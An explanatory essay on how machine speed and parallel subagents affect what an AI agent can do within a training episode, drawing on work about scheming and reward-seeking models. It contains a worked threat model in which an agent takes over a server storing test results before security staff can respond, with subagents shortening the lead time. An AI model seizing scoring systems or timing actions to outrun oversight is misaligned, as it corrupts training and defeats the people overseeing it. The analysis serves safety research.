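# Machine speed and parallel subagents: what an AI agent can achieve in minutes or hours

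## What is an episode, and why might a short one limit the harm an AI can do?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands on a computer, edit files and open web pages. It keeps taking such steps until it finishes its task or runs out of time. It can work faster than a person and start copies of itself to handle parts of the task at the same time, so it may do in a few hours what would take a person weeks.

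A misaligned model is one with goals its developers did not intend. One kind would aim only for a high score on its current task, so it would have no reason to pursue a plan whose benefits come next year. This is somewhat reassuring, depending on how much an agent can do before the task ends.

### How training scores an episode

Agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a task, and a grader (a person, a set of software tests or another model) gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is, roughly, the stretch of activity that one score covers.

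*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Alibaba for long tasks such as writing a whole software package from a description. The model attempts each task sixteen separate times. When an attempt ends, a grader scores whatever work it left behind, even if time ran out and the work is half-finished. The system compares the sixteen scores, and training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and the choices in the worse ones less likely. Training can also use the text of subagents, the further instances that the main agent starts to do parts of the job, with the same score as the attempt they belong to.

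A single final score therefore has to cover hundreds of steps, some of which helped and some of which did not. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that as the number of decisions grows, training adjusts more actions together without revealing which of them mattered. An early choice of strategy may show its effect only many steps later. To do well, an agent has to consider in the first minute how its actions will affect the result hours later. In this sense, a long episode teaches a model to look ahead.

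### Two meanings of the word

The word "episode" has a loose sense and a strict one, and the argument about harm relies on the strict one. The distinction comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training to gain power later.

The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or one conversation between a chatbot and a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Suppose a model acts at noon, and nothing that happens after three o'clock can affect how training adjusts it. The incentivized episode then ends by three, and training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens later. Carlsmith adds that if training runs from January 1 to July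 1, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing that happens after July 1 could have affected the training.

The period developers call an episode is often the same as the incentivized episode, but it may not be. For example, each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If a day is also the incentivized episode, training will teach the agent to take the point. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues on a similar choice. Agents trained with one standard method, policy gradients, learned to take the point. With another, Q-learning, some agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though in theory the method ignores rewards in later episodes. For those agents, the incentivized episode was longer than a day, so anyone who relied on the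 day being short would have misjudged how far ahead training was pushing them to look. From here on, "episode" means the incentivized episode.

An episode in this sense continues past the agent's last command. In the Alibaba system, the grader works after the attempt is over and may try again if grading fails, so anything that changes the score before grading finishes is still part of the episode. Carlsmith warns that developers who go back and edit old scores could unintentionally make the episode much longer, since they might teach a model to care that nobody ever edits its score.

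A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* is a model whose final goal is to score well on the current episode, regardless of what happens afterwards. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who wants good performance reviews for their own sake. A *schemer* also tries to score well in training, but only to help itself or other AIs gain power later, in pursuit of goals that extend beyond the episode. A schemer may therefore behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity, which a reward-on-the-episode seeker has no reason to do.

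Nobody can infer from the training method that it will produce a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely without determining which goals, if any, the model develops to produce them. Still, the possibility is no longer purely theoretical. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, notes the first signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking. It is also somewhat unclear what "a high score" would mean to such a model. Its goal might concern the grader's opinion, the data the grader sees, or the number in the database, and each would give it a reason to interfere with something different.

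### The argument from short episodes

With these terms the comforting argument is short.

1. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants only what pays off before the episode ends.
2. Large harms, such as taking over a company's computer systems or taking power away from people, need a long time, longer than an episode lasts.
3. Therefore a reward-on-the-episode seeker will not pursue large harms.

Carlsmith makes this argument more carefully. He supposes that no AI takeover and no seizure of the scoring process will be feasible for at least six months. A reward-on-the-episode seeker with a shorter episode then has no incentive to work towards either, or to help another AI that does. It might even report the other AI's plan, if reporting raised its score. The conclusion follows because the supposition is stated in calendar time. Carlsmith adds that longer episodes make this less reassuring. If episodes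 lasted a month, such a model would have an incentive to join any effort to seize the scoring process that would bring it reward within the month.

The looser version above has a weak point in premise 2, which relies on large harms taking a long time. (Premise 1 leaves open whether such an agent would want control over anything beyond its task, but that is a separate question.) People believe large harms take long mostly because a break-in at a large company, a fraud or a campaign of persuasion has in the past taken people weeks or months of work, and it is natural to assume an AI would need as long.

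But "it takes three months" can mean two things. *Wall-clock time* is time as an ordinary clock measures it. *Human-equivalent time* is how long a skilled person would need for the same work. The two are about the same for one person at a desk, apart from nights and weekends, but they can differ for an agent. Suppose a job has a human-equivalent time of 160 working hours, or about a month. An agent that works twenty times as fast as a skilled person would finish it in eight hours of wall-clock time.

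An episode ends at a particular time, so the argument needs a claim about wall-clock time. The evidence for premise 2 is mostly about human-equivalent time, which is how long a person would take to do the same work. Converting human-equivalent time to wall-clock time requires knowing how fast the agent works.

Carlsmith draws a related distinction between "calendar time" and "model time". A model might measure its tasks in steps or in tokens, the units of text (about three quarters of an English word each) that a language model produces one at a time. Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, and worries that a model that had learned to think in steps might form goals that extend past the episode's end. The distinction also matters here because a limit in hours puts no fixed limit on steps or tokens. In the long tasks that Wang and colleagues describe, a single attempt uses around a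 million tokens within hours, though that count includes text the model rereads at each step.

Premise 2 can still be true of some harms, because some involve delays that a faster agent can't shorten. A bank may settle payments overnight, for example, or an official may answer letters only on Tuesdays. The premise therefore has to be judged separately for each harm, and a test helps with that.

### A test for leverage

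*Leverage* here means control over systems, money or people that lets an agent do more than it could through its own actions alone. Its *lead time* is the wall-clock time between the agent's first step towards gaining it and the moment the agent can use it. The *response time* is the wall-clock time the affected people or automatic systems need to notice what is happening and stop or reverse it. Leverage is within an agent's reach when its lead time is shorter than both the time left in the episode and the response time.

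For a single agent working alone, the lead time has two parts:

$$L = \frac{W}{s} + D$$

*W* is the work in human-equivalent hours, *s* is how many times faster than a person the agent works, and *D* is the waiting time that speed cannot shorten.

Suppose an agent has six hours left in an episode in which it must write a piece of software, and it would score higher if it controlled the server that stores the test results. Gaining that control would take a skilled person 40 hours. The agent works ten times as fast, so it needs four hours, plus half an hour of waiting for a scheduled job on the server to run, which makes the lead time 4.5 hours. The security staff read the server's alerts in the morning and would need eleven hours from the agent's first step to notice the intrusion and lock the agent out. The agent can therefore gain this leverage before it is locked out, and has an hour and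 a half to use it before the episode ends. An estimate based on the human's 40 hours would have wrongly concluded that the episode was too short.

The result is sensitive to each of the numbers, as a few changes to the same case show.

| Change to the case | Lead time | Time left | Response time | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 h | 6 h | 11 h | Yes |
| Only three hours of the episode remain | 4.5 h | 3 h | 11 h | No |
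| An automatic system locks the agent out after ten minutes | 4.5 h | 6 h | 10 min | No |
| The scheduled job means a wait of 20 hours | 24 h | 6 h | 11 h | No |
| The same 20-hour wait, but the agent is 100 times as fast as a person | 20.4 h | 6 h | 11 h | No |

In the last row, the agent is ten times faster than before but gains less than four hours, because nearly all of the lead time is waiting. Speed helps very little when *D* is large, but if *D* is near zero, a fast enough agent can fit almost any amount of human work into an episode.

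A reward-on-the-episode seeker loses nothing if people undo its work the next morning, as long as its score has been recorded by then. A lockout after eleven hours may be a good recovery for the company, but it does not make the attempt less attractive to an agent whose episode ended five hours earlier.

### How long episodes last in 2026

An episode may last only seconds when training scores a single chatbot reply, but developers now also train agents on tasks that take an afternoon. For the smaller of Wang and colleagues' two models, an attempt lasted 1.93 hours on average. The longest of the sixteen attempts at each task averaged 2.96 hours, and it reached four hours or more on about 10% of tasks. For Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen 3.8, the longest attempt reached four hours or more on 61% of tasks, though a typical attempt was shorter. On 38% of tasks, Qwen 3.8's longest attempt ended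 only because it hit the overall time limit, which the developers had already raised for this model.

In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) set out to make an agent's runs longer. They chained five programming tasks into one because they reasoned that a model learns to work for hours, or even more than ten, only from tasks that take that long. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a correct result and a further 0.5 if a second model judged that it had done something especially valuable in the latter half of the run. After training, the agent worked for an average of 0.58 hours on one set of test tasks and 3.56 hours on a harder set, and it could work for more than ten hours on very difficult problems. Zhang and colleagues add that the leading commercial models can work for several days at a stretch.

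The runs of several days on record took place outside training. For example, OpenAI's agents ran for days in a security evaluation in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It seems likely that training episodes of a day or more exist or soon will, because long tasks are so useful. But training needs many episodes, which limits how long each one can be. Carlsmith makes this point about a model that is supposed to maximize a company's profit over a year: there isn't enough time to run many year-long episodes.

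The hours people spend supervising agents have not grown to match. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp and Pakhomov, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published research result while a person checked on it once a day. If that were the only check, a problem could go unaddressed for close to 24 hours, several times the length of the training episodes at Alibaba.

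## How much faster than a person can a single AI agent work?

The amount of work an agent can do in an episode depends on *s*, how many times faster than a person it works. Engineers can measure quite precisely how fast a model produces text, and companies advertise the figures. Far fewer people have timed an agent and a person on the same job, so any value of *s* is partly a guess.

### Why a model writes one token at a time

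Each time a language model runs, it produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can't begin the hundredth before it has the ninety-ninth, no matter how many chips it runs on.

A model generates new text one token at a time, but it can process all the tokens of an existing document in parallel. An agent may therefore read a long log file in seconds but need many minutes to write one of the same length.

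Each run, or *forward pass*, takes the text through the model's layers. Large models have dozens of layers, and at each one the chips fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. If several chips share the model, they also have to exchange partial results before the next step can start. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how long these operations take.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 8 billion weights that fill 16 gigabytes. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so it reads all the weights in about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The chip therefore spends nearly all its time fetching weights, and it has to fetch them again for the next token.

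Providers reduce this waste by batching, or running many users' requests through the model together. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for every request in the batch. On these figures, about 300 requests can share a pass before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Larger batches than that slow token generation for every user.

To go faster, a provider can split the model over more chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. But then the chips spend time exchanging results. In the simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token is

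$$t = 2c\,(\sqrt{n}-1) + \frac{\max(R,\; bA)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips and *b* the number of requests in the batch. *R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and *A* the time it would need for one request's arithmetic. The formula takes the larger of *R* and *bA* because a chip can read and calculate at the same time. The delay *c* comes from communication. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and a millionth of a second for a message to pass between neighbouring chips, so *c* is 0.128 milliseconds for a model with 32 layers. The square root is there because each exchange involves roughly √*n* chips.

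As *n* grows, the reading time shrinks and the communication time grows. There is therefore a top speed that no amount of money can beat on a given type of chip. If the batch is small enough for reading to take longer than arithmetic, the shortest possible time per token and the number of chips that achieves it are

$$t_{\min} = 3\,c^{2/3}R^{1/3} - 2c, \qquad n^{*} = \left(\frac{R}{c}\right)^{2/3}$$

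Llama 3 8B runs fastest on 11 chips, at 966 tokens a second, compared with about 206 on a single chip. With 100 chips the formula gives only about 425, though engineers would switch to a different pattern of connections long before reaching 100. Doubling the memory speed cuts the time per token by only about a fifth, because *R* enters the formula as a cube root.

Larger models are slower. The same calculation gives at most 234 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights, and 56 for GPT-4, based on outside reports of its design. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. The rule agrees well with measurements on Google's PaLM models, which took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

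Speculative decoding can also make agents faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single pass, keeping everything up to the first token it rejects. The resulting text has the same statistical properties as text the large model writes alone. Erdil finds that a model with 405 billion weights can run twice as fast at the same cost if it accepts 80% of the drafted tokens.

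The other effect slows agents down. For every new token, the chips must also read stored data about all the earlier text, which is long once an agent has worked for an hour. With 100,000 tokens of history, Mistral Large 2 needs 36 gigabytes of this data per request, on top of 244 gigabytes of weights. Batching can't spread the reading of this data across requests, because each request has its own history.

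### Speeds in 2026

OpenAI gets its highest speeds from hardware made by Cerebras, which builds one very large chip from a whole silicon wafer. Much of the data traffic that slows down a group of ordinary chips can then stay on that chip. In February 2026 OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), it produces more than 1,000 tokens a second.

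Six months later, that sort of speed no longer required a smaller model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 13, 2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model. This is up to 14 times as fast as the Standard service, which implies that Standard runs at about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI opened Ultrafast only to selected customers and some of its own developers, and planned to expand access as capacity grew.

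Training episodes probably run at speeds closer to Standard. A developer who needs many thousands of attempts cares mostly about the cost per token, which is lowest when ordinary chips process large batches. Developers could switch to faster hardware if waiting for the longest attempts became more expensive than the hardware itself.

All of these services handle text much faster than people do. The human figures below are rough averages for adults using English, and the conversion assumes three quarters of a word per token.

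| | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 50 | 1.1 |
| Person speaking | 150 | 3.3 |
| Person reading silently | 240 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 2,400 | about 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to about 34,000 | up to 750 |
| Codex-Spark | over 45,000 | over 1,000 |

So GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 50 times as fast as a person types in the Standard service, and nearly 700 times as fast in Ultrafast. Using either number for *s* would be a mistake. A programmer spends most of the day thinking, reading and waiting, so typing twice as fast would hardly shorten it. The model does much of its thinking by writing, and may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before it changes one line of code. Some tokens may also belong to an approach that the agent later abandons.

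In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human working day. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

### What waiting does to a fast agent

An agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to compile, tests to finish and websites to respond. When OpenAI compared Codex-Spark with the larger model, it estimated how long a task takes by adding up the time spent writing output, reading input, running tools and waiting for the network. A faster model shortens only the time spent writing and reading.

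Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the effect on the total. If a fraction *f* of the original time speeds up by a factor *k* and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

$$G = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose a job requires 200,000 tokens of output. This takes about 62 minutes at 54 tokens a second and 4.4 minutes at 750, which is 14 times as fast. If the agent also has to wait 20 minutes for its tools, the job takes 82 minutes at the lower speed and 24 at the higher one, which is only about 3.3 times as fast. Even if the model wrote instantly, the job would take 20 minutes.

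| Waiting for tools | Total at 54 tokens/s | Total at 750 tokens/s | Gain | Gain if writing took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 min | 4.4 min | 14× | no limit |
| 5 min | 67 min | 9.4 min | 7× | 13× |
| 20 min | 82 min | 24 min | 3.3× | 4.1× |
| 60 min | 122 min | 64 min | 1.9× | 2.0× |

The waiting, *D* in the lead-time formula, takes up a much larger share of a fast agent's time than of a slow one's. Five minutes of waiting is 7% of the job's total time at 54 tokens a second and more than half at 750.

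Some of the waiting can be shortened too. While developing Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that the model's speed was only part of the problem, and cut the extra delay in each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80%. An agent can also save time by running a small test instead of the full set, or by writing the next piece of code while a test runs. But it can't shorten a test that takes an hour, let alone [delays in factories, laboratories or government offices].

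### How long the same work would take a person

The best-known measure of what agents can do is given in hours, and people often misread it as how long an agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a *time horizon* for each leading model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers paid skilled people to do software tasks and timed those who succeeded, then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

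A model with a horizon of eight hours can do about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. The horizon does not depend on how long the model takes to finish them, which could be one hour or ten.

Horizons have grown very quickly. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's newest figures were published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays press coverage of that update, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish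 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. METR (2026) acknowledges that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the task set it introduced in January 2026, and it used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

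A tenfold increase in the time a person needs for a task also doesn't always make the task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was therefore a much bigger achievement than going from three minutes to 30.

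A larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since most have clear instructions and a result that software can check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If they succeed about half the time at that length, their horizon on such work is a tenth to a twentieth of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability, with METR-style estimates 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Some tasks that employees give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, but the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it.

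METR's tasks may be a fair guide to attempts to gain leverage by getting into a server, because the agent can check at once whether it got in and some of the tasks are cybersecurity tasks. They may be a poorer guide to persuading an official, where the agent has no such test.

### Agents and people on the same task

Few published studies report how long a person and an AI agent each took on the same task. METR has this data for its own tasks, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, because the exact time varies so much with the provider and the setup. Agents write faster, but METR attributes their speed largely to taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they have less to look up.

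The condition "on the tasks they complete" is important because failed attempts also take time. An agent that takes an hour per attempt and fails half the time needs two hours on average for one success, even if it can tell when it has failed and can always try again.

A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models, each with a person in charge. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The paper gives no time for an agent or a person working alone.

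The answer also depends on which person the agent is compared with. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An agent 20 times as fast as a contractor would be only one to four times as fast as a maintainer. An intruder in an unfamiliar system is in the contractor's position, so the contractor's time is the better estimate of *W*. The defenders are more like the maintainers, so once they have noticed an attack, the agent's speed advantage over them may be much smaller than its advantage over a human intruder.

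With those warnings, we can roughly estimate *s*. Suppose the job with 200,000 tokens and 20 minutes of waiting would take a skilled outsider eight hours. An agent at Standard speed does it in 82 minutes, about six times as fast, which fits METR's "several times faster". An agent at Ultrafast speed does it in 24 minutes, about 20 times as fast.

Five such jobs in a row make a working week, which would take the agent 6.8 hours at Standard speed and two hours at Ultrafast speed. Many of the training attempts at Alibaba lasted at least two hours, but few lasted 6.8. In four hours at Ultrafast speed, the agent would have time for two weeks of work, but a task of that length is beyond the current horizon even on METR's tasks. At that speed, a single agent is limited more by what it can do reliably than by time.

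### How far speed alone might go

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case, a *speed superintelligence* that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological one. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day. The physical world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so Bostrom expects that it would prefer to work with digital objects.

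Bostrom's case is a thought experiment and doesn't address whether anyone could build such a system. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern makes an engineering argument, starting from a demonstration in which a model on Cerebras hardware finished a small programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern lists several ways to cut that time. Developers could train models to reason in fewer tokens, shrink the models, design programming languages that need less text, or build chips with one model's weights wired in permanently. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if together these cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster.

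Nobody has combined these methods, and some may make a model less capable, so the estimate shows what physics seems to allow more than what engineers are likely to achieve soon. Gwern also argues that speed can partly replace intelligence when there is an opponent. For example, a trading program slightly faster than its rivals can win most of the trades without being smarter.

Amdahl's law applies here as well. Erdil notes that a message to a server and back can take around 100 milliseconds. If the task included one such exchange, its duration would fall from 1,600 milliseconds to 110, a speedup of about 15 times instead of 150. Between two machines in the same data centre, the exchange takes less than a millisecond, so the agent would keep nearly all of the gain. The fastest agents would therefore have their greatest speed advantage when working with systems close to the computers they run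 on. In training, those systems include the machines that run the tests and store the scores.

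## What do parallel subagents add, and when do they stop helping?

An agent that can start copies of itself can divide a job among them to finish sooner, or have them all attempt the same task to make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Dividing a job helps only until the steps that must be done in sequence take up most of the time. Repeated attempts help less when the copies fail in the same places, as copies of one model tend to do.

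### How an orchestrator runs a job

The orchestrator is the instance that divides up the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) breaks the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which subagent should do what, what the agents should tell each other, how to combine the results, and when to stop.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The orchestrator starts a subagent with a message that describes its part of the job. The subagent works on the same files as the orchestrator but has its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. The orchestrator can then give it more work. Because the conversations are separate, the subagent starts without the clutter of the orchestrator's earlier work, and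 its own dead ends stay out of the orchestrator's conversation. But it has to find out for itself anything that the message left out.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went wrong. The coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The orchestrator spent the first 17.5 minutes studying the original and writing the code that all the parts would share. It then divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds, and waited for the whole group to finish, assuming they could take up to two hours. Only two had reported back when the 40 minutes ran out, so the orchestrator never merged or tested anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

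### The critical path

Some steps in a job can't start until others have finished. The longest chain of such steps is the *critical path*, and the job can't take less time than this chain does, however many subagents share the work. If one agent would need a time $T_1$ for the whole job, and the critical path takes $T_\infty$, then the time on *m* workers is

$$T_m \ge \max\left(\frac{T_1}{m},\; T_\infty\right)$$

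The first term is there because *m* workers can do at most *m* minutes of work per minute.

Suppose a research job takes 3 minutes of planning, 60 searches of 2 minutes each and 7 minutes of merging the results. One agent needs 3 + 120 + 7 = 130 minutes. The critical path is the planning, one search and the merging, which take 3 + 2 + 7 = 12 minutes.

| Subagents | Rounds of searching | Total time | Lower bound |
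|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 130 min | 130 min |
| 10 | 6 | 22 min | 13 min |
| 30 | 2 | 14 min | 12 min |
| 60 | 1 | 12 min | 12 min |
| 600 | 1 | 12 min | 12 min |

The first ten subagents save 108 minutes, and the next 50 save only ten more. Going from 60 to 600 saves nothing, because 540 of them have no search to do. They could help if each search were split into ten 12-second pieces, but the job would still take 10.2 minutes, since planning and merging take ten. This is Amdahl's law again, but here the limit is set by steps that can't be divided rather than by waiting. In practice, merging would probably take longer with 600 reports to read than with 60. If just one search took 20 minutes instead of two, the whole job would take at least 30.

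For a team of agents, the lead-time formula needs the critical path in place of the total work:

$$L = \frac{C}{s} + D$$

Here *C* is the length of the critical path in human-equivalent hours. The agent that needed 40 human hours of work to gain control of a server might spend 30 of them examining 30 separate parts of the network, an hour each, and the other ten on steps that must be done in order. With 30 subagents, *C* is 11 hours. At ten times human speed this takes 1.1 hours, and the half-hour wait brings the lead time to 1.6 hours instead of 4.5. An agent with only three hours left in its episode could therefore gain control of the server with subagents but not alone.

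### Kimi's agent swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained an orchestrator to shorten the critical path. *Kimi K2.5*, its announcement of a model released in January 2026, describes an "agent swarm" of up to 100 subagents that can take 1,500 steps between them. The April version, K2.6, raised this to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 steps, according to the company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the subagents search different niches at the same time.

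In training, only the orchestrator's weights changed. The subagents stayed frozen, because if both had changed it would have been hard to tell whether a good result came from good planning or good searching. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, since orchestrators otherwise tended to do everything in series. That reward alone would have encouraged them to start many pointless subagents, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards finished subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fell to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

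Moonshot AI also counted *critical steps* instead of total steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage, the critical-step count adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and its three subagents take 5, 8 and 20, the stage counts as 22 critical steps, although the agents took 35 altogether. A fourth subagent would reduce the count only if it took over some of the slowest one's 20 steps.

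On wide searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm to reach the same performance. Moonshot AI says this cuts wall-clock time by a factor of up to 4.5, and it gives the same figure for the version with 300 subagents. So even on wide searches, which are about as easy to divide as any work an agent does, the speedup was far smaller than the number of subagents.

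The gain in minutes may also differ from the gain in steps. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use a similar measure and note that it ignores slow tools, communication and competition for resources. They trained the subagents too, and judged separately whether each subagent's report had helped. This cut the critical path by 24.5% and raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on a test of hard web searches, compared with training that gave every agent the team's score. The reward did not include speed, but Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports may spare the orchestrator from searching again.

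In tests of other orchestrators, the number of subagents explained little of the time saved. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 examples across eight kinds of task. The orchestrators could not use tools themselves, so they had to delegate. The study measured how many subagents ran at once on average, and how much longer the same work would have taken in series. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided needless waiting and repeated work.

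Merging results was the models' weakest skill overall. It held them back most when they had to write a long survey from separate drafts or fill in a table from many web searches. Good orchestration still raised scores considerably. With GPT-5.4 in charge, a pool of weaker models averaged 50.5 points across the eight tasks, while the best of those weaker models averaged 24.4 alone. Some of that difference comes from GPT-5.4's own planning ability, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using more agents.

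### What coordination costs

The bound assumes that dividing a job creates no extra work. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, identify two costs that a single agent avoids. Subagents have to rediscover things the orchestrator already knows, such as why it chose a certain design. Someone also has to reconcile their outputs, for example when two subagents have given the same thing different names. If $\tau_i$ is the cost of subtask *i*, a group of subtasks is worth running in parallel only when

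$$\sum_i \tau_i > \max_i \tau_i + C_{\text{rediscover}} + C_{\text{reconcile}}$$

The left side is the time it takes to do the subtasks one after another, and the right side is the time the longest subtask takes plus the two kinds of overhead.

SquidAgent, which is built on this rule, first tries to reduce the overhead. Each subagent starts from a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it has little to rediscover, and the orchestrator writes down shared conventions before the subagents begin. The system then runs a group in parallel only if its estimate for doing the work in series is more than 1.9 times its estimate for doing it in parallel, a margin that allows for bad estimates.

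On nine writing, planning and programming tasks, SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code working without it, and the results were about equally good. Lin and colleagues also tested six other systems, most of which use several agents, and five produced finished work more slowly than Claude Code alone. When SquidAgent ran every possible group in parallel, its output per second fell by 32% on the four tasks where they tried this. In one task, a mathematics reference book, the six chapters were worth writing in parallel, but the four appendices referred to each other so often that writing them one at a time was faster.

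SquidAgent estimates the length of subtasks in tokens because models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.77 for tokens and only 0.16 for time. Lin and colleagues explain that models tend to estimate as if a human were doing the work, and so expect a job to take days. This might matter for a reward-on-the-episode seeker, since a model that thinks its plan needs three days may not try it in a four-hour episode, even if it would take an hour. Relying on this error would be unwise, because developers have good reasons to train models to plan their time better.

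How the orchestrator divides a job can matter more than whether it divides the job at all. In the experiments in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a single agent took 800 seconds to complete a programming project. Agents that split the project file by file took 806 seconds and cost 44% more. Their parts didn't fit together, so they had to redo some of them. When the split kept closely related code together, the agents took 442 seconds and cost 28% less than the single agent.

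Ordinary coding agents often divide jobs badly among subagents. Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without subagents. With subagents, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and the average run took longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and task set. Subagents saved at least a fifth of the time in only 46 of the 366 cases that an agent solved both ways.

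They also went through all 1,062 runs with subagents and found coordination failures in 650. The most common failure was starting so many subagents that the time or token budget ran out. In other runs, the orchestrator ended subagents too early, or agents overwrote each other's work.

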